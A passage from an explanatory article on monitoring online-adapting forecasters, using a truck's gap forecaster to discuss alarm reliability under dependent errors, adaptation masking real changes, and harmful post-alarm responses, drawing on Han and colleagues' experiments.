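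Using only every 96th score restores the guarantee if the monitor has the true forecast and the noise is independent. Han and colleagues prove this for the artificial series but not for a learning adapter. On the real series, this thinning sharply reduced alarm-level crossings but did not make the monitor reliable everywhere, because real errors also cluster for other reasons. The frozen models' errors crossed the alarm level in all 45 runs under one scaling method and in 39 under another. With a stricter threshold, set for a nominal false-alarm probability of one in 100 million, the original monitor still raised alarms in at least 87 of 90 runs.

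Schirmer and colleagues obtained far better results, but the two experiments differ importantly. Their guarantee assumes independent data, and their alarm responds to the size of the error rather than to any change in its pattern. A truck's successive forecasts are more like Han and colleagues' series than like separate photographs.

### What learning hides from the monitor

An alarm can also miss a real change. Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change into the real series. The adapter adapted to it within 96 steps, so its errors looked normal again, while the frozen model's error scores were still 14 to 17 times their usual level after 2,000 steps. A different type of detector, run for 960 steps, found the change in 28 of 45 runs when it used the frozen model's errors and in none when it used the adapter's. It raised no alarms in the 45 matching runs without a change.

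Adaptation is meant to correct errors quickly, so the alarm's silence is not always a fault. But the operator may still need to know that conditions have changed. For example, if the truck's forecaster adjusts to slowly weakening brakes, its forecasts stay accurate while the distance the fallback needs keeps growing.

The frozen model's signal was slow and imperfect. In a longer test, a live detector that used every 96th score found the change in 43 of 45 runs but raised false alarms in 8 of the 45 runs without a change. The median delay was 405 or 501 steps, depending on how the labels arrived, and on hourly data 405 steps is almost 17 days. The detector's theoretical guarantee did not hold because the errors remained dependent.

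A real system cannot know all 96 future values when it makes a forecast, so Han and colleagues tested two realistic kinds of feedback, one that waited for all 96 values and one that used each value as it arrived. Across three models and five series, the frozen model also forecast better than the adapted one in 29 of 30 comparisons. The median increase in error from adapting was 60% with the first kind of feedback and 34% with the second. When the adapter received all 96 values immediately, which is impossible in use, it improved the forecasts in 12 of 15 cases, so an evaluation that supplied the values this early would have favoured the wrong model.

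Adaptation can also reduce error. After a lasting change, and with feedback available in real use, the adapter's error was 16% to 73% of the frozen model's on four of the five series, but 2 to 323 times as high on the weather series. Another correction method improved the forecasts in all 12 cases outside the weather series.

### When the response makes things worse

After an alarm, Han and colleagues' full system made the adapter less certain of what it had learned and let it learn faster for 50 steps. It also suspended the check that normally limited the influence of extreme errors. This helps if the world has really changed but does harm if the latest data are faulty.

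After one disturbance of about three steps in the weather series, the system's errors grew out of control with immediate feedback in every run for two of the three forecasting models. For the third, the final error was 2.57 to 3.06, compared with 0.36 for the same adapter without a monitor. Resetting the adapter's certainty was enough by itself to cause the failure. Removing only that reset reduced the number of runs that went out of control from 60 to 1, out of 450 runs. With delayed feedback, the full system went out of control in only two runs, but it still had the highest error of the four main versions on the undisturbed weather data.

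A simpler rule that limited or ignored extreme errors handled isolated disturbances better. However, it intervened at about 34% of ordinary steps, rather than the 0.1% its design implied. It also failed under some lasting disturbances because it kept rejecting data that the adapter needed.

The study covers one main adapter, five fixed series and forecasts of 96 steps. Most repetitions used the same data with different random numbers, so the 45 runs do not cover 45 independent situations. The forecasts also had no effect on what happened next, whereas a truck's forecast can make the truck brake, which changes the gap being forecast. These experiments do not show whether that feedback would make the alarms better or worse.

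### An alarm for the truck

Engineers could run a frozen copy of the truck's forecaster beside the learning one and compare both forecasts with the radar readings. If the learning version does worse than the frozen one on the same drives, the truck can go back to the frozen version. If the frozen version's errors rise while the learning version's stay low, the learning version has adapted to a change that its own errors don't reveal. The change may be in the brakes, the traffic or the gap-keeper, and it may be an improvement, so engineers still have to investigate.

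The extra copy needs computing power and eventually becomes outdated. The method is also harder to apply to the gap-keeper itself. If a frozen gap-keeper runs without controlling the truck, the radar cannot measure how well it would have driven, because the truck would have been somewhere else under its control.

The monitor also needs labels that do not overlap. If the system makes a five-second forecast every second, the monitor should use at most every fifth one. The alarm in the betting example needs about 12 forecasts at a 30% failure rate, so it would take about a minute instead of 12 seconds, and the truck would travel 1.3 km in that time. Even this spacing may be too short. Using one forecast per trip, as for the conformal margin, would make the data more independent, but the alarm would take about 12 trips. Engineers could also reserve some measurements for the monitor alone, but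 this would leave the forecaster less data to learn from.

All of these delays are too long for the alarm to stop a single bad command, so the fallback still has to do that. The alarm can limit how long a deteriorating forecaster stays in use. A cautious response would stop the learning and lengthen the gap, because faster learning could spread the damage from a faulty sensor. But if the road has really changed, stopping the learning sacrifices accuracy when adaptation might help most. The longer gap protects the truck in both cases until engineers have found the cause, though it uses some extra fuel.
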